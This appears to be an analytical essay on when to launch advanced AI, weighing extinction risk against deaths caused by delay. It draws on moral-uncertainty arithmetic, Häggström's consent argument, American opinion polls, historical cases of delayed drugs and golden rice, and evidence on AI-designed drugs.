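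Suppose a planner has 60 percent confidence in a person-affecting view and 40 percent in the total view. Launching AI today would carry a 10 percent risk of extinction. Two years of safety work would lower the risk to 9.2 percent, and ten years would lower it to 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but the death rates used for the wait are realistic. Under each view, the best option scores 100 and the worst scores 0.

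| Option | Extinction risk | Living people who survive the wait and the launch | Person-affecting score | Total-view score | Combined score (60:40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10% | 90.0% | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Wait two years | 9.2% | 89.3% | 89 | 80 | 85 |
| Wait ten years | 9% | 84.2% | 0 | 100 | 40 |

A planner who follows only the more likely view launches now, while one who multiplies the number of lives at stake by the confidence in each view waits ten years. Compared with a two-year wait, about 400 million more living people lose their chance of a long life, but the extra 0.2 points of safety are worth 2 × 10^20 future lives. The planner would still wait ten years with only one-in-a-billion confidence in the total view. Using the scores instead keeps the view with the bigger numbers from always deciding the outcome, and leads to a two-year wait.

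In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests treating the person-affecting view as a caucus in a "moral parliament", where delegates represent different moral theories. If the delegates could bargain, they might well agree on two years, since each side would get most of what it wants. Bostrom had planned to work out the best timing on an impersonal view as well, but left that for later, so he doesn't give a launch date that combines the two views.

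The scores depend on which options the planner considers. Suppose the planner adds a 100-year wait that would lower the risk to 8.9 percent. Hardly anyone now alive would survive it, so it becomes the worst option on the person-affecting view and makes a ten-year wait seem less bad by comparison. The ten-year wait then beats the two-year wait by about 92 to 89, although the planner's beliefs and the facts about both options have not changed.

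## The case for caution on behalf of people alive today

People can want AI to slow down even if they care nothing for future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now, but he has come to see it as an impractical detour in arguments about AI. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks why anyone would argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone alive by 2030.

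### What living people would lose

Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. About a quarter of them are under 15, and most of those can expect to live about sixty more years even without advanced AI. A 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths. That is more than the 63 million people who die in an ordinary year, who are also much older on average than the population as a whole.

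Bostrom also considers people alive today, but he still arrives at fairly early launch dates because he expects a successful launch to give each of them more than a thousand years of life. A cautious parent could reply that a child's sixty years are nearly certain, unlike the thousand. Delay puts only the thousand at risk, while a failed launch would also take away the sixty.

In 2018, Gregory Lewis made a rough estimate of what it is worth to reduce extinction risk if only existing people count. He began with 7.6 billion people, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. On those figures the average person had 32.5 years left, and extinction would cost 247 billion life-years. He assumed a 1 percent chance of extinction over the century, or 1 in 10,000 each year, and supposed that a project costing $1 billion a year would remove a hundredth of that risk:

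247 billion × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 247,000 life-years for $1 billion

That is about $4,000 per life-year. Lewis actually used a range of values for each input, which gave an average of $9,200 and a range of $1,500 to $26,000. The best charities in poor countries save life-years more cheaply, but health services in rich countries often pay far more. Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is a good buy even for someone who ignores future generations, though probably not the best one.

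His 1 percent covers every cause of extinction and is far below the risk many people now fear from AI alone. One reader of the estimate assumed a 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within 50 years, and again supposed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk. Each life saved would then cost $125, compared with $3,000 to $7,000 for a charity that hands out mosquito nets. Further reductions in risk would probably cost more. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* includes one calculation in which cutting existential risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion, which would save lives 20 times more cheaply than the best charities. The next point might cost over $100 billion, which would make it less than twice as cost-effective as those charities.

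All these figures depend on how much risk the money removes, which nobody has measured. If only people alive today count, the same project is also worth more now than in ten years, because by then some of those people will have died and the rest will be older. A critic calculated that waiting would raise the cost per life-year from about $9,000 to $12,000.

Like Jones's figures, Lewis's estimate supports spending on safety more directly than it supports delay, which may cost lives as well as money.

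### Häggström's demand for consent

Häggström also objects that AI companies are risking people's lives without asking them. He imagines a taxi reaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks the passenger, who is traveling with two close relatives, whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The driver did ask, though, while OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his company's products might endanger.

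Five minutes is a trivial gain, as Häggström acknowledges, unlike a cure for cancer. The example would be fairer if one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge. That passenger might beg the driver to jump, and the others might agree, but the driver would still have to ask them.

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient hears about the risks and can refuse. Häggström doubts that this idea suits technologies that affect everyone. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop any large project, and this would halt the technological progress that created so much wealth. Without a veto, some people face the risk against their will. Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Häggström cites, thinks it is wrong to call this informed consent, because individuals can't opt out.

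Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. In the 2025 paper, this means democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he says that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which even he might find excessive, and sets the minimum at consent from a solid majority of the world's population. These are very different standards. Americans could elect a government that favored fast AI development, but they are only about 4 percent of the people who would face the risk, and no existing institution could hold a worldwide vote.

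The 2026 reply also argues that Bostrom neglects what people want. His model mostly measures the length and quality of people's own lives, but people care about other things too. Häggström, for example, cares about future generations, so a model that included his preferences would have to give those generations some weight, even if it counted only the preferences of people alive today.

Häggström guesses that if ordinary people were asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would call the question crazy rather than name even 1 percent. He considers it paternalistic to reply, as a defender of Bostrom might, that these people are confused and would want an early launch if they thought clearly. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he does object to offering people longer lives at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone. That figure comes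 from an extreme case in Bostrom's paper, but a launch at a 19 percent risk would also impose a danger that most people never accepted.

People differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that someone would accept in return for continuing AI development. He puts his own at 2 percent, because humanity faces other dangers that AI might remove. Häggström doesn't give a number for his own limit, but says it is far below the current risk, which he thinks is at least 10 percent. He also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If each new model carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

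### People who would die waiting

People who die during a delay don't consent to it either. If a law stops AI development, for example, an 80-year-old with heart failure may lose his only chance of living much longer. If nobody may worsen another person's odds of survival without consent, then stopping AI development requires consent as much as launching advanced AI does.

One possible answer is that the 80-year-old man already has heart disease, while a launch would create a new danger. This depends on the disputed distinction between harming people and failing to help them. Another answer is that a failed launch would kill him too, along with everyone who wanted to wait.

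The blogger Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people endanger one another all the time. A commuter may run someone over, and a conversation may pass on the flu. He concludes that the argument depends on how large the risk is, not just on whether other people's lives are at risk. He is right that small risks don't require everyone's permission. But drivers don't decide for themselves how much danger to impose. Legislatures set speed limits and require licenses, and voters can replace the legislators, which is close to the collective consent Häggström wants.

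A worldwide majority vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it would not make it fair to each person. If the majority chose a launch, the minority would face a risk they had voted against. If it chose delay, some of those who wanted a launch would die before it happened. The very old would have particular reason to worry about being outvoted, because younger people far outnumber them.

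### A cancer patient's daughter who would rather wait

Some people who could lose a great deal from a delay want one anyway. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Her mother, who has the same mutation, was diagnosed with breast cancer at 45. In her Atlantic essay *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, Pierson writes that surgeons removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, when she was 35. One in four women with her mutation develops breast cancer by age 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk.

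Pierson met Amodei when she was 20 and he was a researcher working on early cancer detection. He later helped her prepare for the scholarship that paid for her doctorate. Amodei now predicts that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade, but Pierson hopes for delays in its development.

Her first reason is that she doesn't expect a cure soon. AI learns quickly in chess because it can play against itself endlessly and see who wins, but cancer research depends on limited data from experiments and trials on people. She also thinks doctors and scientists haven't made full use of existing AI. She would welcome more powerful systems if a cure were their only result, but she believes they will change too much else before society is ready.

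Her example is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic at first blocked most basic questions about biology to keep people from using the model to make bioweapons, which made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A couple of days later, the American government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. The episode suggests that releasing a model sooner doesn't always bring its medical benefits sooner. It also shows that precautions can delay medicine even when nobody slows model development.

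According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), Pierson concludes that she would wait longer for medical gains if the delay gave society more time to deal with threats such as inequality, surveillance and AI in warfare. Her case therefore doesn't depend on a high risk of extinction. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) similarly asks whether people would want to live with an AI powerful enough to cure cancer.

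Pierson's willingness to wait is striking because she has so much at stake, but she can't consent for other patients. She has a high risk of a disease that doctors can screen for and sometimes prevent, while someone whose cancer has already spread may have only months to live. Her choice is also easier because she expects AI to do little for cancer soon. A reader who shared all her worries about society but expected a cure within five years might reasonably choose differently. Barnett would also dispute her hope that existing tools can do much of what is needed.

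### What the public wants

Most Americans share Pierson's wish for slower progress. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,140 American adults, in which 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76 percent agreed, as did 54 percent of Republicans.

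Other pollsters got similar answers earlier in the year. For *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults, who could also answer "not sure", as 16 percent did. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in a poll for The Economist.

| Poll of American adults | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
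| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

People who say AI is developing too fast may be worried about something other than extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a report on the September poll, quotes a 58-year-old truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many thought the same about protecting workers. About half thought promoting technological innovation was that important.

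In YouGov's poll, 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace of AI was about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults. This is surprising if people judge AI mainly by its promise of longer life, because Bostrom's model implies that older people should be keener on speed. But the question didn't mention medicine, and older people may have found less use for AI.

Two polls asked people to choose between speed and care. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 percent wanted faster breakthroughs, even if that meant mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News survey of registered voters. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach to manage risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay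 ahead of countries like China.

Both questions make caution easy to choose. "Get it right" suggests that going slowly will work, which is one of the main things in dispute, and "breakthroughs" could mean anything from a better chatbot to a cure for leukemia. Someone who readily accepts a delay in breakthroughs might hesitate if asked about postponing a sick parent's treatment by two years. The answers also don't amount to support for a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about the scientific advances it could bring.

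None of these questions measures whether people want to live to 150, or what chance of extinction they would accept for a cure. Häggström's guess that ordinary people would dismiss such a gamble is plausible, but these polls don't test it. They also cover only Americans, while he asks for a majority of the world's people. People in poorer countries might answer differently, as Jones expects.

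## How deaths caused by delay are counted

Estimates of the deaths caused by a one-year delay in advanced AI range from about three million to more than sixty million, partly because people count different things.

### Three ways to count

The simplest method counts everyone who dies during the delay, about 62 million people a year at the 2024 rate. This count is right only if AI would end all death on the day it arrived. Even at the death rate Bostrom expects after a successful launch, about 6 million of today's 8.2 billion people would still die each year.

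A second method counts only the deaths that AI would eventually prevent. Suppose that B people die each year, that AI's treatments would in time prevent a fraction f of those deaths, and that AI arrives d years late. The number of deaths caused by the delay is then about

B × d × f

Assuming 62 million deaths a year, a one-year delay causes 62 million deaths if AI would have prevented all of them, 15.5 million if it would have prevented 25 percent, and 3.1 million if it would have prevented 5 percent. The right percentage depends on how much AI could improve medicine and how many patients the treatments would reach.

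Ordinary medicine would prevent some of the same deaths without advanced AI, so those deaths should not be attributed to delay. If ordinary medicine would prevent a fraction g by the time AI's treatments spread, the number of deaths caused by delay falls to B × d × (f − g). With f at 25 percent and g at 10 percent, a year's delay causes 9.3 million deaths instead of 15.5 million. Ordinary medical progress can be large. According to Columbia Business School, the economist Frank Lichtenberg calculated that drugs launched since 1982 add 150 million life-years annually across 22 countries.

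The third method counts disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Ten years with a condition that reduces a person's health by a fifth count as two DALYs. Health economists use DALYs to measure the harm from disease and quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) to measure the benefit of treatment. Both units include suffering that a count of deaths leaves out.

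### When the deaths would happen

Almost all the deaths caused by a one-year delay in AI would occur after that year. Suppose that without the delay, AI would arrive in 2030, its first treatments would reach patients in 2035, and their use would spread steadily until they prevented a quarter of all deaths from 2055 onward. With the delay, each of these steps happens a year later. Nobody dies in 2030 because of the delay, since the treatments would not have existed until 2035 anyway. But once they would have started to spread, the delayed world is a year behind, and about 775,000 more people die each year. Over twenty years, this adds up to 15.5 million deaths. After that, the death rate is the same as it would have been without the delay.

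A delay therefore mostly endangers people who are not dying now. Josh Cason objected to a moratorium in 2023 on behalf of terminally ill patients, but those patients would probably have died with or without one.

It also means that distributing the treatments faster could make up for a delay. In this example, if they took 18 years to spread instead of 20, the lives saved would equal those lost to a one-year delay. Governments could use the extra year to prepare clinics and speed up trials. A supporter of faster AI could fairly answer that governments should do so anyway, and save even more people by not delaying.

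### Old patients, children and aging itself

A drug that saves an 80-year-old from a heart attack leaves her with the same risk of cancer, stroke and dementia as other people her age. She might gain six years, some of them in poor health. A treatment that slowed aging would lower all these risks, so she could gain much more. The table shows the losses from a one-year delay under different assumptions about what AI achieves. The first row uses the 4.9 million deaths of children under five in 2024, and the others assume that AI prevents a quarter of all deaths.

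| What AI would do | Deaths from a one-year delay | Gain per person saved | Healthy years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End deaths of children under five | 4.9 million | 60 years in full health | 294 million |
| Cure single diseases in people of about 80 | 15.5 million | 6 years at 70% quality | 65 million |
| Delay aging by 20 years | 15.5 million | 20 years in full health | 310 million |
| Keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old | 15.5 million | 1,400 years in full health | 21.7 billion |

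Ending the deaths of young children would save less than a third as many people as curing single diseases in old people, but more than four times as many healthy years. The last three rows have the same number of deaths, but the healthy years lost differ by a factor of more than 300. Two people who agree on f can therefore reach very different estimates of the healthy years lost to delay if only one of them expects AI to defeat aging.

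The table leaves out people who survive the delay but spend it in worse health. About 800 million people are over 65. If a treatment for aging improved their quality of life by a tenth, they would lose 80 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) for each year of delay, even if the treatment saved no lives.

### Slow drug approval

Economists have tried to measure the harm from delaying several earlier technologies, starting with medicines. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe deformities in babies, the United States began to require proof that new drugs worked, not just that they were safe. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. After weighing the value of the missing drugs against the money patients saved by not buying useless ones, he put the net harm to patients at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions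 (Mulligan 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*).

Peltzman's result is an amount of money, and it assumes that the law caused the whole decline. Gieringer (1985) points out in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* that the decline began some months before the law took effect, and that foreign countries had a similar one. Drug companies may also have chosen to be more careful after thalidomide. In addition, a company's sales don't measure how much good its drugs do, since useless patent medicines once sold very well.

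Gieringer counted deaths instead, using a rule that amounts to B × d × f. If a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, a one-year delay causes 1,000 deaths. He looked at diseases, such as high blood pressure and stroke, that had become less deadly partly because of better drugs, and asked medical experts how much of the improvement to credit to the drugs. His best guess was that between 1960 and 1977 the drugs had lowered deaths by 33 to 68 a year per 100,000 people. For the 1977 American population of 220 million, that is 73,000 to 150,000 fewer deaths a year. By his rule, delaying all those drugs by a year would have killed about that many Americans in total, spread over the 17 years. The wide range comes from uncertainty about drugs that doctors had already used for years.

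Faster approval can also kill people. A 1992 law let drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for quicker reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that quicker access to drugs saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But that upper limit was based on voluntary reports of side effects, which miss most cases. One of the unsafe drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks. An estimate from the medical records of Californian patients implies that Vioxx alone killed 39,000 to 62,000 Americans. At about 16 years of life per death, that is 630,000 to 1 million life-years, at least twice what the faster reviews saved. An FDA official disputed the estimate, and the agency might have approved Vioxx under the old rules too. Even so, the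 harm from approving one widely used drug may have outweighed the gains from faster reviews of all the others.

### Golden rice

Scientists genetically engineered golden rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Children who lack vitamin A can go blind and are more likely to die of infections such as measles. Developers had a prototype in 1999, but as of 2026 no country grows the rice commercially, according to *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (Olvera, 2026). The Philippines approved planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

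Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that a ten-year delay of golden rice cost India at least 1.4 million life-years. They started from a study that put India's losses from vitamin A deficiency at 2.3 million DALYs a year. Under that study's pessimistic assumptions, golden rice would prevent about 204,000 of these a year, or 9 percent. Over ten years that comes to 2 million DALYs, or 1.4 million after discounting later years at 3 percent a year. The calculation is again B × d × f, with a burden of disease in place of a number of deaths. They describe the loss as having happened over the previous decade, but they also assume that farmers would have adopted the seed gradually, so part of the loss would come later.

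The figure of 1.4 million life-years is easy to misread as 1.4 million lives. An article by the Genetic Literacy Project (2014) has "lives" in its web address, although the article itself correctly says life-years. If each child who dies loses 28 healthy years, a figure that Olvera uses, 1.4 million life-years equals about 50,000 deaths.

The more serious criticism is that the rice wasn't ready. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that farmers could have planted it in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call that claim "silly" in *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020). They note that as late as 2017, the institute developing the rice said it still had to breed varieties suitable for Asia and show that they improved people's vitamin A levels. Many families with deficient children have no land to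 grow rice on, and Stone's surveys of Philippine farmers suggest that most commercial growers wouldn't plant it. The Philippines halved its rate of childhood deficiency with ordinary nutrition programs.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that they took the 2002 date from experienced breeders and that regulation itself slowed the breeding. Developers could have worked on several versions of the rice at once, but getting approval for each would have been very expensive. They also say they studied India because no other solution was close there. Their point about breeding is reasonable, but it changes what they are measuring from the loss caused by keeping a finished crop off the market to the difference between the actual history and one in which looser rules led to faster research. That difference is much harder to estimate. If the rice would not have been ready until 2012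 even under looser rules, regulation caused none of the ten-year loss.

Olvera, research director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, made a larger estimate, covering eleven countries from 2006 to 2024. She calculated how many children died of vitamin A deficiency, subtracted those whom supplements already protected, and assumed that use of the rice would have grown slowly toward 70 percent of the harvest it could replace. She arrived at about 106,000 deaths, with a range of 71,000 to 141,000. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) attributes the deaths to Greenpeace's campaign against the crop, though Stone and Glover's account suggests that slow breeding was also responsible.

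Her range covers uncertainty about how much vitamin A lowers child mortality, but other assumptions matter just as much. She assumes 65 percent of the beta-carotene survives months of storage, but also lists a measurement of about 13 percent after ten weeks. Using 13 percent in her formula lowers the total from 106,000 deaths to about 40,000. The estimate also looks high compared with other data. The Global Burden of Disease study attributes around 17,000 deaths in 2021 to vitamin A deficiency, while in Olvera's model, golden rice prevents 10,300 deaths that year.

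Most of the harm in Olvera's estimate comes from blindness, which a count of deaths would leave out. The deaths account for about 3 million lost years of healthy life. She also estimates that 210,000 to 425,000 children went blind and that each lost 21 healthy years, for a total of 4.4 to 8.9 million years. The blindness figure is probably too high, because Wesseler and Zilberman report that more than half of children who go blind from the deficiency die within a year. Those children can't have lived for decades without sight, so the figure should be less than half as large.

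### Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines saved far more people than golden rice could have. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) modelled the pandemic in 185 countries and estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths in their first year. The estimate rises to 19.8 million if the model is fitted to excess deaths, which include unrecorded Covid deaths.

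The average is 1.2 million lives saved a month, but a one-month delay in the vaccine would not necessarily have caused that many deaths. Few people had the vaccine in the first weeks, and the harm from a delay would have depended on whether a wave of infections arrived during it. The estimate also compares the actual year with one in which nobody had a vaccine. In such a year, governments and individuals would probably have taken more precautions, which would have prevented some of the deaths but greatly disrupted daily life.

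Mulligan concludes that the fast approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it helped the economy recover as well as protecting people's health. He also includes a harm that most studies of slow approval leave out. While people wait for an approved treatment, many take unproven ones that the FDA doesn't control and that may be dangerous. Similarly, a slowdown in AI might leave patients following medical advice from a weaker model that makes more mistakes.

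### What slower aging would be worth

Researchers have also estimated the monetary value of treatments for aging, though the treatments they imagine do not yet exist. In *The economic value of targeting aging*, Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) used American data to estimate what people would pay for longer and healthier lives. They estimated that slowing aging enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and adding ten years $367 trillion.

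Both figures are the value of having the treatment at all, not the cost of delaying it by a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, postponing a $367 trillion benefit by a year loses about $11 trillion, which is more than a third of what the American economy produces in a year.

Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, directly estimate the value of getting a treatment for aging sooner. They assume that one will come eventually, so research can only bring it forward. Their hypothetical treatment delays age-related decline by 20 years. If people worked for 60 years instead of 40, the workforce would grow by half but the population by only a quarter, which would raise income per person by about 25 percent. A larger population would add roughly another 25 percent by producing more ideas and sharing fixed costs such as roads. On these assumptions, having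 the treatment one year sooner would be worth $10 trillion to Americans in better living standards alone. Kuruc and Manley value the extra years of life separately, at 30 percent or more of annual income.

About half of the $10 trillion depends on the disputed claim that larger populations make everyone richer, and the rest depends on people choosing to work until 80. The benefits would also build up over decades, as healthy people reached ages at which they would otherwise have retired or died. The value of the extra years themselves is better supported, because it is based on what people already pay to avoid health risks.

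There is also disagreement about whether the value of treating aging depends on whose lives count. *Aging research and population ethics* suggests that aging research is very valuable on a person-affecting view, but less clearly so for someone who also values creating new people. Kuruc and Manley reply that it does well on both views, because it adds good years of life without requiring anyone new to be born.

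### Known products and inventions not yet made

When governments hold back a product that exists, researchers can check much of the calculation. They can use trials to measure how well the product works, count the people who need it, and sometimes compare countries that have it with countries that don't. By the late 1960s, British doctors were using drugs that the FDA had not yet approved, so the FDA's critics could see how specific drugs affected patients. Nobody can make such a comparison for advanced AI, because no country has it.

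Even for known products, the estimates vary widely. The optimistic assumptions about golden rice in India give a loss about seven times as large as the pessimistic ones. The evidence is weaker still for medicines that companies never developed, because nobody can test them or say which patients they would have saved. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who blame the 1962 law for six decades of lost lives because it led to fewer useful drugs. They may be right, but their claim depends on the effects of drugs that were never developed.

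A cure from advanced AI has more steps left than a known product does. Someone has to build the AI, the AI has to find a treatment that people would not have found anyway, and the treatment has to pass its trials and reach patients. If each of these four steps had a 70 percent chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be 24 percent. A known product can also fail to reach people, as golden rice may have done, but it has already passed some of the earlier steps.

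That uncertainty justifies lowering the estimate, but not setting it at zero. Kuruc and Manley compare research on aging today with research on infectious disease in the mid-19th century, when nobody knew whether medicine would ever do much about the main causes of death. Life expectancy then doubled in little more than a century. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI will prevent a quarter of all deaths, and it otherwise prevents none, a year's delay would still result in 3.1 million expected deaths.

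## Whether advanced AI would soon reduce deaths from disease and aging

How many deaths a delay would cause depends on what AI can do for medicine and how soon. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that AI will bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. That period begins once millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields are working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

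### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei imagines an AI that would do a biologist's whole job. It would design experiments, run them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invent new methods. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or a better microscope. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

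His evidence is that the same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once. This evidence is somewhat one-sided, because historians forget the many neglected ideas that would have failed.

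Amodei also explains why intelligence alone won't be enough. Hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes, and he expects other factors to limit progress once brilliant AI is abundant. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, good data are scarce, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits change slowly, and nobody can get around the laws of physics. Because many experiments must be done in sequence, he doubts that even a superb AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year.

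By the end of this period, he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent or more, and notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would cut them by 64 to 87 percent, and a 95 percent cut would take about 150 years.

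Amodei kept to this timetable in 2026 but put more emphasis on regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and warns that without reform, AI will "jam or overload" that process. That wait would take up most of the decade in which he expects the cures, so his forecast now depends on governments changing the rules.

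### From an idea to a treatment

Developing a new drug usually starts with choosing a target, such as a protein involved in a disease, and finding a molecule that acts on it. Finding a molecule worth developing normally takes three to five years from the choice of target, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. Researchers then test it in animals for toxicity, which can take months or longer. Phase 1 trials test its safety in a small group of people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works in patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing drug in more patients. If the results are good, a regulator reviews them, a company manufactures the drug and doctors begin to prescribe it.

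Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, put a drug's chance of approval at about 8 to 12 percent once it enters human trials. Cancer drugs do worse. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that their three trial phases take 10.8 years on average and that fewer than 5 percent of the drugs pass all three.

So far, AI has mainly shortened the search for drug molecules. Khairil and colleagues report that it makes early discovery 30 to 70 percent faster, which would save roughly one to three and a half years, but they find no clear improvement in the chance of approval. Even if AI could design a perfect molecule immediately, testing and review would still take 7 to 8 years.

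AI also speeds up paperwork. Merck says drafting a trial report now takes 80 hours instead of 180, and Novo Nordisk says it has cut the time for some documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, which collects these claims, notes that all of them come from companies that use or sell the tools. A final report usually takes 83 days after researchers close the trial's database. Finishing it instantly for each of three trials would save about eight months in total.

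### AI-designed drugs at the end of 2026

No regulator has yet approved a drug that generative AI designed. The leading candidate is rentosertib, which the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of older people that scars the lungs. No existing drug can reverse it. Insilico used AI to pick the target and design the molecule, and *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this took about 18 months. The company then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

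*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the phase 2 trial, in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 ml among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml among the 17 on placebo. A gain of about 80 ml is enough for patients to benefit, but the groups were very small. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the true difference between the two groups anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 250 ml. Side effects or other health problems affected 83 percent of patients on the highest dose and 71 percent of those on placebo.

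Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. Drug Target Review reports that the trial will recruit 320 patients across China and treat them for 52 weeks, so it can't finish before September 2027.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. In a phase 3 trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5 percent of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 percent for the older pill deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, discusses the results in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026). The FDA plans to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

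Whether AI discovered zasocitinib depends on how one defines AI discovery. IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, traces the drug to physics-based computer modeling that began around 2016 and aimed at a target already known to be useful. If the FDA approves the drug in March, development will have taken about 11 years, which is no faster than usual. The drug treats psoriasis, which rarely kills, so it would relieve suffering but do little to reduce deaths.

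Jayatunga and colleagues counted 75 AI-discovered drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarizes their results. Of the 24 drugs with phase 1 results, 21 succeeded, or 87 percent, well above the 40 to 65 percent typical of the industry. In phase 2, 4 out of 10 succeeded, which is about average.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the contrast to what each phase tests. Success in phase 1 depends mostly on whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI seems to be good at designing such molecules. Success in phase 2 depends on whether acting on the target helps patients, which requires an understanding of the disease. Part of the phase 1 advantage may also come from many AI companies choosing familiar targets, which were less likely to cause safety problems.

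Ten drugs is a small sample, and with 4 successes the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Drugs also take years to reach phase 2, so these results come from older AI, and molecules designed with the models of late 2026 won't have phase 2 results for some time. The trials completed so far therefore can't confirm or refute Amodei's forecast about much more capable systems.

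### Human trials of treatments for aging

Most of the extra years in Bostrom's model come from defeating aging, for which there is much less evidence in humans. Amodei expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century and that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. But the earlier increase came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, as he acknowledges, and many treatments that work in rodents fail in people.

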